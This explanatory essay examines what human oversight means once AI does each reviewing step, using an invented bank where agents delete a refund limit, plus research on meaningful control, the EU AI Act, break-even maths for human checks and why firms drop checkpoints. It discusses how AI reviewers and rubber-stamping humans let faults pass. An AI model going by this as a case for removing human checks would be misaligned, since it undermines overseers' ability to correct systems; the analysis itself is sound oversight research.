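# What remains of human oversight once AI performs every component task of reviewing

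## What does a reviewer do, task by task?

Reviewing means checking someone else's work. Programmers review each other's changes to software, auditors examine companies' accounts, and content moderators decide which posts may stay on a website. All three jobs exist partly to provide human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, correct and stop what a system does, not just their presence while it runs. AI can now do much of the work in each job, including drafting the verdict, so what people still contribute has become less clear.

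Suppose a bank's refund code rejects any request made more than 90 days after a purchase. Customers complain, and an employee passes the complaint to an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human input between them. The agent finds the 90-day limit, deletes it, runs the tests and submits a pull request, which is a proposed code change for others to review before it is merged into the main version. Another agent reviews the pull request, reports no serious problems and marks it as ready. An engineer reads the short summary and clicks "approve". That night the bank starts refunding some customers twice. It had always passed older disputes to the card network, which returns the money itself, and the limit was there to prevent customers from receiving both refunds.

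The bank is invented, but parts of its arrangement are now ordinary. Stripe's *Minions*, an account of the payments company's in-house agents, reports that its engineers merge over a thousand pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. InfoQ (2026) later put the figure at over 1,300. The code moves well over $1 trillion a year. People review all of these changes, and more people look at each one than at the imagined bank. The engineer who started the agent looks at the result, then asks a colleague for a review.

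The bank's engineer contributed at least a sign-off, the formal act by which a named person approves a piece of work. Whether the engineer contributed anything more depends on what happened before the approval. The engineer may have read the change and asked why the limit existed, but looked in the wrong place and drew the wrong conclusion, which would be an honest mistake in a real review. If the engineer would have approved the change whatever it contained, it was rubber-stamping, which means signing off without an examination that could have led to refusal. Or the engineer may have had a note about the card network open on screen and discounted it because the reviewing agent had raised no alarm. That would be automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, against other available evidence. The three cases look the same from outside, so telling them apart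 requires looking at the steps before approval.

### The component tasks

A component task is one separable step of a reviewer's work. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) describes these steps for code, based on 34 real reviews by ten developers at a multinational software company. The developers thought aloud while a researcher sat beside them. They picked a change, worked out its context (who wrote it, in which part of the code) and then its purpose, and seldom went back to those questions. They then repeated a loop of understanding the code, assessing it, assessing the change as a whole and choosing what to do next, until they voted. Reviews took 19 minutes on average, ranging from one minute to 75.

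Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, observed 25 reviews by ten experienced reviewers and found much the same order. They also found that reviewers compare a change with both the solution they expected and the one they would consider ideal. The bank's change would have passed the first comparison, since the complaint suggests deleting the limit. It would have failed the second only if the reviewer knew about the card network.

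Auditors face a different constraint, since they cannot look at everything. The Center for Audit Quality's *In-Depth Guide to Public Company Auditing* (2011) describes how auditors assess where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, set the scope accordingly and test a sample. For moderation, *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes six phases: definition, detection, evaluation, enforcement, appeal and education. These accounts divide the work differently, but nine component tasks fit all three jobs reasonably well.

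| Component task | Code review | Financial auditing | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to examine | Pick a change from the queue by urgency, size and expertise | Assess risks, set the scope, draw a sample | Screen uploads, take user reports or search for violations |
| Gather context | Find out who wrote the change, where it belongs and why | Learn the business, its industry and its internal controls | Look at the account, its posting pattern and the local setting |
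| Compare with a standard | Project conventions, the stated purpose, the expected and ideal solutions | Accounting rules | The platform's rules and the law |
| Detect faults | Bugs, missing tests, unsafe or unreadable code | Misstatements, through error or fraud | Posts or accounts that break a rule |
| Rate severity | Tell a blocking fault from a small repair | Judge materiality: would a reasonable investor care? | Judge how serious the violation is |
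| Explain | Comment on particular lines | Document the evidence and the conclusions | Tell the user which rule applied |
| Decide | Approve, comment or request changes | Form an opinion on the accounts, or decline to give one | Leave up, label, restrict, remove or suspend |
| Sign | Record an approval that counts towards merging | Approve and issue the audit report | Act with the authority of the platform or community |
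| Follow up | Check the corrected version | Report to the audit committee, reassess the client each year | Hear appeals, correct the rules and tools |

The table has no row for Kamara and colleagues' definition phase, in which the rules are written, because reviewers mostly apply standards that other people wrote, although volunteer moderators on sites such as Reddit also write some of their own. The match is loosest for signing, since an auditor's approval is a documented professional act, whereas a moderator may remove a post anonymously.

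### Information and standing

Most of these tasks produce information. A list of faults or a severity rating is equally useful whoever made it, as long as it is correct. Deciding, signing and later answering for the result (which is less a step than a position the signer is left in) are different because they require standing, which means that some rule or institution has to recognise whoever performs them. Even if the reviewing agent at the bank had written exactly what the engineer would have written, its report would not have cleared the change for merging.

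Programming tools make the distinction visible. At the company that Heander and colleagues studied, reviewers vote from −2 to +2 on each change, which needs a total of at least +2 to be accepted. Automated tools can vote too, but usually under separate labels such as "Verified", so that nobody confuses their scores with people's. GitHub, the website where many teams store and review their code, published *Code review in the age of AI* in 2025. It placed accountability with the developer who hits "Merge", and its subtitle promised that developers would "always own the merge button".

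GitHub has since partly relaxed that position. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) explains that Copilot, the company's AI assistant, now includes in every review an assessment of whether the change is ready. This assessment does not count towards the approvals a change needs, but administrators can turn on a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot submit an approval that does count. They can also limit these approvals to certain files.

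An organisation gives a reviewer standing and can give it to software by changing a setting, so standing is not an ability that AI lacks. If the imagined bank used GitHub, its engineer's click might have been necessary only because nobody had changed that setting.

A reviewer's standing to approve work can also depend on their relation to it. When a team requires approvals, GitHub does not count one from the person who asked Copilot to make the change, so someone else must approve it. Auditing has a much older and stricter rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of public-company auditors, requires a second senior auditor to approve each audit before the client may use the report. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, a reviewer from the same firm must be a partner or hold an equivalent position, and generally cannot have led either of the two preceding audits.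 The standard also comes close to banning rubber-stamping, because the reviewer may approve only after a review done with due professional care, and only if that review has left them aware of no significant deficiency.

The PCAOB's *AS 1201* lets the partner who leads an audit get help with supervision, but the help "does not replace or reduce" that partner's responsibility. The partner must still personally review enough of the documentation to determine that the significant judgments were appropriate.

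Compliance Week reported that 42 percent of the audit firms the PCAOB inspected in 2022 received a criticism connected with these second reviews. Such a criticism does not prove that anyone signed without reading, but the figure is a reason not to compare AI with an imaginary human reviewer who always reads everything.

Approval rates don't help much in spotting rubber stamps either. About three-quarters of the reviews that Heander and colleagues watched ended in a positive vote, while only five of the 25 in Gonçalves and colleagues' study ended with direct approval. Part of the gap probably comes from local custom, since Heander's developers often voted yes and attached comments, trusting the author to deal with them. Gonçalves's team had also sought out people with a reputation as great reviewers.

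Handing over the information tasks can also do harm. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system for online communities in which a bot questions banned users who want to return. The system is meant to cut moderators' workload while leaving the final decision to them. Users who abandon the questions never reach a moderator, so the moderators control every decision they make, but the bot's procedure determines which cases they decide. The summary on the bank engineer's screen had a similar effect because it left out the reason for the limit, and that reason raised the one question worth asking.

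### Three degrees of delegation

"AI does every task" can describe quite different arrangements. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what machines can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Each task in a review therefore has its own level of automation, and the common combinations fall into roughly three degrees.

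In the mildest arrangement, AI assists with each task and a person still does it. The bank's engineer would read the refund change line by line while Copilot flagged suspicious spots. Under guidance for developers at the UK's Ministry of Justice, developers decide whether each of Copilot's suggestions applies, and Copilot does not replace human review, testing or responsibility for the code. Importantly, the engineer forms their own view and can compare it with the AI's.

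At the next step, AI does each task and a person checks each result. The agent would state why it thinks the 90-day limit exists, and the engineer would check that claim before the agent went on to look for faults. A wrong guess would at least be written down where someone could see it. But this is slow, and the checking may take up much of the time the AI saves. It also works only if people notice the AI's mistakes, which needs to be tested by experiment.

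In the third degree, as in the bank example, AI does all the tasks in sequence and a person sees only the last output. This arrangement is called an AI chain here. If the agent misunderstands the context at the start, the misunderstanding carries over into the comparison, the list of faults and the severity ratings, but the summary may show no trace of it. Some content moderation went further years ago. When a platform filters posts automatically at upload, detection, evaluation and enforcement can become a single step, as Kamara and colleagues note, and no person needs to see even the last output.

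Earlier research on pilots and other operators warned about such roles. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cautions against turning people from active controllers into passive monitors, especially where society still holds them responsible for what the system does.

For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, 25 of them at a large European bank. Almost all expected AI to take an active part in reviewing code. Only two raised the possibility that AI would both write and review code with no human involved, which the researchers call "unsupervised software engineering". One of the two thought this would fail because an AI reviewer may miss a mistake because the AI made it.

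The phrase "a human reviewed it" is compatible with all three degrees, and so tells an outsider very little.

### Three candidates for what is left

If AI can do the component tasks, people might still supply judgment, accountability or coordination.

Judgment is deciding well where the standard does not settle the answer. For auditors, the PCAOB's *AS 1000* defines it as "applying relevant training, knowledge, and experience" to reach informed decisions and well-reasoned conclusions. Apart from assuming that an auditor is a person, that definition does not obviously rule out a machine. In its 2025 article, GitHub expected some work to stay human, such as weighing trade-offs in a system's design and deciding whether to build a feature at all. That was a software vendor's opinion about the models of the time, and it does not establish a lasting limit. At the bank, the question for judgment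 was whether to accept late refunds at all, given how they would affect the arrangement with the card network.

Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. A human reviewer can remain accountable even after AI has taken over every other part of the review. One developer in Dorner and colleagues' survey expected human review of AI-written code to remain mandatory "to avoid any law suits". That reason applies even if the reviewer doesn't improve the code and contributes little beyond a name on the approval.

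Coordination means keeping people's knowledge and plans aligned, so that those who depend on a piece of work know what changed and why. The programmer Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, thinks this is most of the point of review. Glyph argues that people tire quickly and are bad at catching bugs, so teams should leave bugs to automated tests and use review to teach newcomers how things are done, let newcomers question it, and notice when the same error keeps coming back. In Heander and colleagues' transcripts, however, the most common theme was assessing the code itself, including whether it was correct and readable, with 315 of 1,159 coded passages. Even so, a team that spends its reviews looking for bugs can get most of the benefit from the conversation. Someone on the bank's payments team presumably knew about the card network, and a five-minute talk with them would have stopped the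 change.

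## What makes human control meaningful?

The engineer at the imagined bank was present and could have refused the change, but it would be odd to say the engineer controlled what happened to the refunds. Arms-control campaigners faced the same problem in the 2010s, when militaries were developing weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention after launch. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on would have satisfied a promise to keep a human "in the loop". The campaign group Article 36 asked instead for "meaningful human control", under which people remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. The phrase won wide support, although policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant.

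### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply that theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with an account of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it was their own and would have responded to strong reasons for acting differently. Someone acting out of a phobia still causes their own behaviour, but the process behind it does not respond to reasons well enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

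Tracking requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If an army uses some method to learn whether children are present at a target, the method tracks that fact only if it would report children when there were some and report none when there were none. A method can have a good record and still fail this test. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but it relied on the snow in most of the wolf photos, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

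Deleting the 90-day limit at the bank was harmful only because the card network already repaid older disputes. The bank would have merged the change whether or not the network did this, so the process did not track this fact or the bank's reason for caring about it. Like the snow that usually accompanied the wolves, the customer complaint and passing tests that the process did respond to usually accompany a sound change.

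One bad merge does not prove that tracking failed in general, because the condition concerns how a process behaves over a reasonable range of circumstances. The engineer who made an honest mistake by looking in the wrong place would have refused the change if the explanation had been where such explanations usually are, whereas the one who rubber-stamped it would still have approved it. Automation bias is a harder case, because that engineer would have refused the change if the reviewing agent had flagged a problem. The outcome therefore responded to human reasons only as far as the agent did.

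Tracing requires the outcome to lead back to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may justifiably hold those effects against them. They need not meet these requirements at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive responsibly when the crash happens, but the responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink.

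Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case involving many people, none of whom satisfies tracing. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The bank's case was similar. The engineer knew whose name was on the approval but did not know about the card network. Someone on the payments team knew about the network but not about the change, and so had no reason to feel responsible for it.

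The words "in a position to understand" are a weak point, though. The engineer could have opened the code or asked a colleague, and if that were enough, almost any sign-off would pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this by requiring users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and requiring designers not to make that check unduly difficult. A summary that omits the reason for the limit makes the check difficult. In a stricter sense, then, human control is meaningful when the outcome responds to people's reasons and can be traced back to a person who actually understood it.

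Neither condition requires a person to act at the last moment. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human operator must decide shortly before each attack. Others reply that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before deployment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders understand such weapons well enough for existing procedures to ensure control. By the same reasoning, a bank could let agents merge some changes alone if a manager who understood the agents' limits had decided which ones. That bank might have more control than one whose engineers approve summaries all day.

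Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. People can also disagree about whose reasons a system should track. The customer who complained had a reason to want the 90-day limit removed, and no definition of control settles how much weight that reason deserved.

### What the overseer needs

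Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement and don't specify what the person doing the review needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that oversight is mainly for reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it requires | The bank's engineer |
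|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would really change the outcome | Present, if withholding approval would have stopped the merge |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what would avert it | Too little, since the summary omitted the card network |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action, stay attentive and carry it through | Probably present, but hard to sustain through a long queue of similar summaries |
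| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk, with suitable regard for other interests | Unclear, since the engineer may mainly have wanted to clear the queue |

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation routinely ignores. An unattractive option still counts. The engineer had causal power if refusing the refund change would have delayed a release and annoyed a manager, but it is much less clear that they had it if a colleague would have approved the same change a minute later.

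Fitting intentions can be hard to secure even though most people mean well, because a job can set one good intention against another. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who has to invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness by the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite apparently weaker candidates. An engineer who started an agent to close a complaint, and then has to judge its work, faces a similar conflict. Requiring people to explain their decisions may make them more careful, but if only overrides require a report, some people will let a doubtful output through to avoid writing one.

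Tedious work can wear down good intentions too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science supervised an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, or making sure borderline cases got a fair grade. The four workshops used an artificial task, so they provide little evidence of how many errors each approach would catch, but they do suggest that telling reviewers to check everything is a poor way to keep them motivated.

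For Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this view, a bank engineer who did not know enough about the situation was not morally responsible for stopping the double refunds, even if the engineer's approval is on record. But responsibility can be traced to an earlier choice. An engineer who chose to approve from summaries, knowing what they tend to leave out, resembles the driver who chose to drink. If the bank imposed the summaries and the pace, responsibility lies with whoever designed the process. The law may assign blame differently.

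Some evidence suggests that people's own sense of responsibility follows the same pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These feelings do not determine who was responsible. But tracing depends on people recognising that they are answerable for an outcome, and a job without real options seems to weaken that recognition.

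Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition an overseer needs. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately keep words such as "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of control. This is reasonable as philosophy, but in practice it lets an organisation declare its own overseers effective unless someone outside it sets a minimum.

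### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, the main provision, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

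These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, those for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

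The delay happened partly because technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow the standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Sterz and colleagues note that in a dispute, courts would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

The bank's refund change would probably fall outside these rules, because neither ordinary code review nor auditing company accounts is among the high-risk uses. Online platforms have their own EU rules. Article 14 is still a useful standard, but the bank does better against it than it should, because the engineer could disregard the agents' output and had a way to stop the change. Sterz and colleagues found that the article covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but contains little that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also noticed that it requires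 people to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. The engineer understood the output well, but the problem was a fact about the card network that was missing from the input.

The Act generally requires providers only to make human checking possible, but it requires the check itself for systems that identify people remotely by physical features such as their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

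Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the general rule for relying on awareness. To their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. But it places the duty on providers, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many causes of the bias, such as workload, training and working conditions. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but does not mention automation bias. A provider might therefore add a warning to the manual and do nothing more. At the bank, that warning would have read something like "the reviewing agent may be wrong", which the engineer surely knew. A deployer could achieve more by halving the reviewers' queue, even if the reviewers became no more aware of the bias.

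Laux and Ruschemeier read the article more strictly. They argue that because the law requires oversight to be effective, companies should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias. They want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as the evidence does. They also warn against overcorrection, because people who learn to distrust a system may start to overrule it when it is right.

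Their proposal would improve the rule, but it would still be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and no one can tell from a single wrong approval whether automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

Often there is no agreed right answer to compare the decision with either. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that selects three out of ten women and four out of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, and the provider has chosen to treat anything below 80 percent as unfair. The employer's overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. If people cannot agree on whether the output was wrong, they will struggle to show that the overseer deferred to it too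 readily.

The 2026 amendments also loosened a related duty. The Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now requires them only to take measures to help staff develop it.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of their data. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with safeguards, or the person consents. An organisation might hope to avoid the article altogether by putting an employee at the end of the process.

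The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. As Laux and Ruschemeier report the judgment, the court looked at the whole process of granting a loan, including what happened before a person at the lender became involved. If the final decision rests decisively on the score, the score can itself be the automated decision, even if the person had formal and substantive power to decide otherwise.

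This is close to tracking, because it depends mainly on what determined the outcome and little on who was authorised to change it. It also means that complying with the AI Act may not be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could give its overseers everything Article 14 of the Act requires, including awareness of automation bias, and still have made an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

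The test will be hard to apply where the scores are usually good, because a loan officer who reads every file and one who reads none may leave almost identical records. Article 22 would not cover merging the bank's pull request, because that was not a decision about a particular person. A moderator who suspends accounts because a model scored them as high risk is closer to the loan officer's position, if the suspension affects the user seriously enough.

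### The case against requiring a human

All these rules assume that a human overseer makes things better. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after analysing 41 policy documents from around the world. In Sterz and colleagues' summary, the criticism is that there is too little evidence that people can reliably do the job such policies give them, and that the requirement may serve to legitimise flawed systems. Ironically, organisations often adopt AI hoping it will decide better than their experts, and then appoint those experts to catch its errors.

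This could happen at the bank. Its managers might have had to show that the agents were fit to change payment code if there had been no human approval step. Instead, they could point to the engineer, and nobody had to test whether engineers notice this kind of fault.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. According to the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an institution would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, and the plan would then need democratic review and approval. Democratic review suits public agencies but has no obvious counterpart in a bank's software team. The bank could easily apply the demand for evidence, though. Before relying on its engineers' approvals, it could plant some faulty changes in the review queue and count how many they stop.

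A human reviewer's failure to catch errors matters less when the reviewer is there for another reason. Sterz and colleagues focus on reducing risk but acknowledge other possible aims, including accountability, trust and human autonomy. They also mention the hope that people will judge unusual cases better than a system does. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises work on oversight for usually centring on the professional who operates the system. Ji argues that the person subject to the decision also needs room to understand, question and reshape it. A banned user who can argue their case before a moderator gains something from the hearing, even if the moderator makes as many mistakes as the model.

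A role that serves these other purposes still has to be well designed. A moderator whose job is to hear people out needs time to listen and the power to change the result. An engineer who is accountable for payment code has to understand it, and a rule that only requires the engineer to approve each merge won't ensure that.

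## When does a human check improve the outcome, and why are checks dropped?

Green doubted that people can reliably catch an AI's errors. Even a reviewer who catches many of them can make the results worse, because people also sometimes overrule an AI when it is right.

### The break-even point

Suppose an AI gets a share e of its outputs wrong, and a person checks every output. The person's catch rate, d, is the share of the wrong outputs that they correct. Their false-override rate, f, is the share of the correct outputs that they wrongly change. The errors left at the end are the ones the person missed plus the ones the person added:

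final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without the check, the error rate would be e. The check therefore reduces errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

which means that the person repairs more outputs than they spoil. Here are two invented cases with 10,000 outputs each.

| | Less accurate AI | More accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 10% | 1% |
| Catch rate (d) | 50% | 50% |
| False-override rate (f) | 5% | 1% |
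| Wrong before the check | 1,000 | 100 |
| Repaired by the person | 500 | 50 |
| Spoiled by the person | 450 | 99 |
| Wrong after the check | 950 | 149 |
| Final error rate | 9.5% | 1.49% |

The person checking the more accurate AI is one-fifth as likely to spoil a correct output as the person checking the less accurate one, but still raises the error rate by almost half. This AI produces 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the person has 99 chances to introduce an error for each chance to fix one. If they catch half of the wrong outputs, they can override only about 0.5 percent of the correct ones before they raise the error rate.

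*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for systems in which an AI model revises an existing answer. The catch rate must be at least (1 − e)/e times the false-override rate, where e is the share of original answers that are wrong. That multiplier is 3 when e is 25 percent and 19 when e is 5 percent. At 5 percent, even a checker who caught every error would do net harm if they turned more than one in 19 correct answers into wrong ones.

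In one of Reitich's experiments, the model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems with 83.8 percent accuracy. When it was then given worked solutions by another model, Mistral, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4 percent. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its own answers and spoiled ten, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. No people took part, but a human check also improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

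Overall accuracy can hide how many answers a check corrects and how many it spoils. Reitich revisits an earlier test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. It may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight correct ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers help therefore has to record each verdict before and after the check.

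The calculation assumes that noticing an error always leads to a fix and that overriding a correct output always produces a wrong one, but neither has to be true. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each rate into two factors. The catch rate becomes the chance of noticing an error times the chance of repairing it, so a reviewer who notices 80 percent of faults but gets only half of those fixed has a catch rate of 40 percent. The false-override rate becomes the chance of a false alarm times the chance that it does damage. The chance of damage may be small in code review, because a programmer whose change is sound can defend it.

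A reviewer can identify a defect and still accept the patch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. Counting review comments would have credited Haiku with 16 catches, even though it accepted all 16 patches.

The catch rate may also fall as the AI improves, since a better AI has already got the easy cases right. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three older models that reviewed their own answers. DeepSeek, the most accurate at 94 percent, corrected 16.7 percent of its errors, compared with 26.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29.1 percent for Claude. Three models are too few to establish a rule. But if people's catch rates also fall as the AI improves, the table overstates how many errors a person catches when checking the more accurate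 AI, because it keeps their catch rate at 50 percent.

The rates also depend on what the reviewer is given. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already worked, and it broke 28 of them. When it also received material from another model that was meant to help, it broke 100. Instructions probably matter too. The critic in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) was told not to assume that an answer was right or wrong, and to flag an error only if it could identify a specific mistake. A similar rule for human reviewers should reduce false overrides, though it would also stop them from acting on a justified hunch.

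### When some errors cost more

So far every error has counted the same, but in practice errors are rarely equally serious. Suppose the bank's AI approves or rejects code changes and an engineer checks its decisions. A missed error lets a faulty change through and leads to 100 hours of repairs and dealing with customers. A false override blocks a sound change and leads to one hour of arguing and resubmitting.

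With the more accurate AI from the table, 100 errors would cost the bank 10,000 hours if nobody checked. With the check, the 50 remaining errors cost 5,000 hours and the 99 false overrides cost another 99, so the total is 5,099. The check makes the verdicts less accurate and cuts the damage almost in half. In general, a check reduces the damage if

e × d × cost of a missed error > (1 − e) × f × cost of a false override

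For this AI, the check does more good than harm once a missed error is about twice as bad as a false override. A check that improves accuracy can also do net harm if false overrides are worse than missed errors. The person checking the less accurate AI repairs 500 outputs and spoils 450, so the check does net harm if a false override is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a missed error. A forum that would rather leave up some spam than delete a legitimate post could easily be in that position.

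The engineer's checks save 4,901 hours across 10,000 changes, or about 29 minutes per change, before subtracting the time spent checking. A ten-minute check is therefore worth doing, and a 45-minute one is not. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.1 percent and nothing else changed, the checks would save only about 400 hours, or 2.4 minutes per change. A missed error would still waste as much time as before, but such errors would be so rare that even a quick look at every change would take more time than it saved.

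The result also depends on whose losses the organisation counts. A platform that wrongly suspends a seller may lose very little, while the seller loses their income. If the platform counts only its own losses, it will drop checks that would be worth keeping if it counted everyone's.

### Why firms remove checkpoints

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for dropping checks that applies even to steps people do better than AI. Its economic model treats work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, review the AI's work on it, or leave it inside an AI chain, where everything before the last output is "beneath the awareness of the human worker".

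Each time AI attempts a step, a person spends some time, t, writing the request and judging the result. If AI succeeds with probability q, the person needs 1/q attempts on average, so the step takes them t/q. In a chain, the person manages only the last step, but every step has to succeed:

expected time for a chain = t for the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to the chain may lead to more failed attempts, but the person verifies the chain as a whole, which takes the same amount of time per attempt however many steps there are.

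Suppose a code review consists of gathering the context, comparing the change with its purpose, and writing up the verdict. AI always succeeds at gathering and writing but succeeds at the comparison only half the time. Managing an AI attempt at any step takes ten minutes. By hand, the comparison takes 15 minutes and the other steps take 30 each.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Minutes | Steps a person does or reviews |
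|---|---|---|---|
| A person does everything | 30 + 15 + 30 | 75 | 3 |
| AI does each step and a person reviews each result | 10 + 10/0.5 + 10 | 40 | 3 |
| A person does the comparison and AI does the rest | 10 + 15 + 10 | 35 | 3 |
| One AI chain | 10/(1 × 0.5 × 1) | 20 | 1 |

Taken alone, the comparison should go to the person, who needs 15 minutes where AI needs 20. The firm still saves time by giving it to AI, because a person in the middle would split the chain and have to deal with the AI's work before and after the comparison. The success rate AI must exceed to be the better choice falls from 67 percent for the comparison alone to 29 percent within the chain. The example adapts one in the paper's appendix, where the person and the AI are equally fast at the middle step. At the bank, someone doing the comparison might have asked why the 90-day limit existed.

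The model is seriously limited as an account of oversight because it assumes that the person recognises every failed attempt from the last output alone and starts again. This amounts to a catch rate of 100 percent with no false overrides, so a failure only wastes time.

Suppose instead that the person notices only half of the failed attempts. Of every 100 attempts at the chain, 50 succeed and 50 fail, and the person misses 25 of the failures. The person therefore accepts 75 reviews, a third of which are wrong. Because the person restarts the chain less often, the average time per accepted review also falls from 20 minutes to about 13, which a manager who looked only at speed would see as an improvement.

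Checkpoints can also disappear suddenly. In another of the paper's examples, a job has a short, hard step that needs a skilled worker, followed by a long, easy one. The paper rates AI quality on a scale up to 1. Between 0.25 and 0.77, the firm has AI do the easy step and keeps the skilled worker on the hard one. Just above 0.77, it becomes cheaper to have AI do both steps in a row, managed by a less skilled worker, although AI then succeeds at the hard step in only about a fifth of attempts. That worker has to recognise failures in a step they may not have the skill to do.

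To see whether real work follows this pattern, Demirer and colleagues examined about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations, taken from O\*NET, a US government database. Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude indicated which tasks people do with AI, and another model, GPT-5-mini, arranged each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. They tested three predictions:

- **AI tasks should come in runs.** The average run was 1.45 tasks long. That is short, but clearly longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random 1,000 times.
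- **Occupations should use less AI if the tasks that suit it are scattered.** Fire service supervisors, sales engineers and history teachers each have 25 tasks, 32 percent of them suited to AI, and those with more clustered tasks used AI for more of their work. Across all occupations, the pattern held under a broad definition of "suited to AI", but a narrow definition gave no clear result.
- **A task should be likelier to go to AI if its neighbours do.** An AI-performed task immediately before or after raised the likelihood by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers compared only tasks of the same detailed type, the effect shrank to four or five points, and tasks two places away made no difference.

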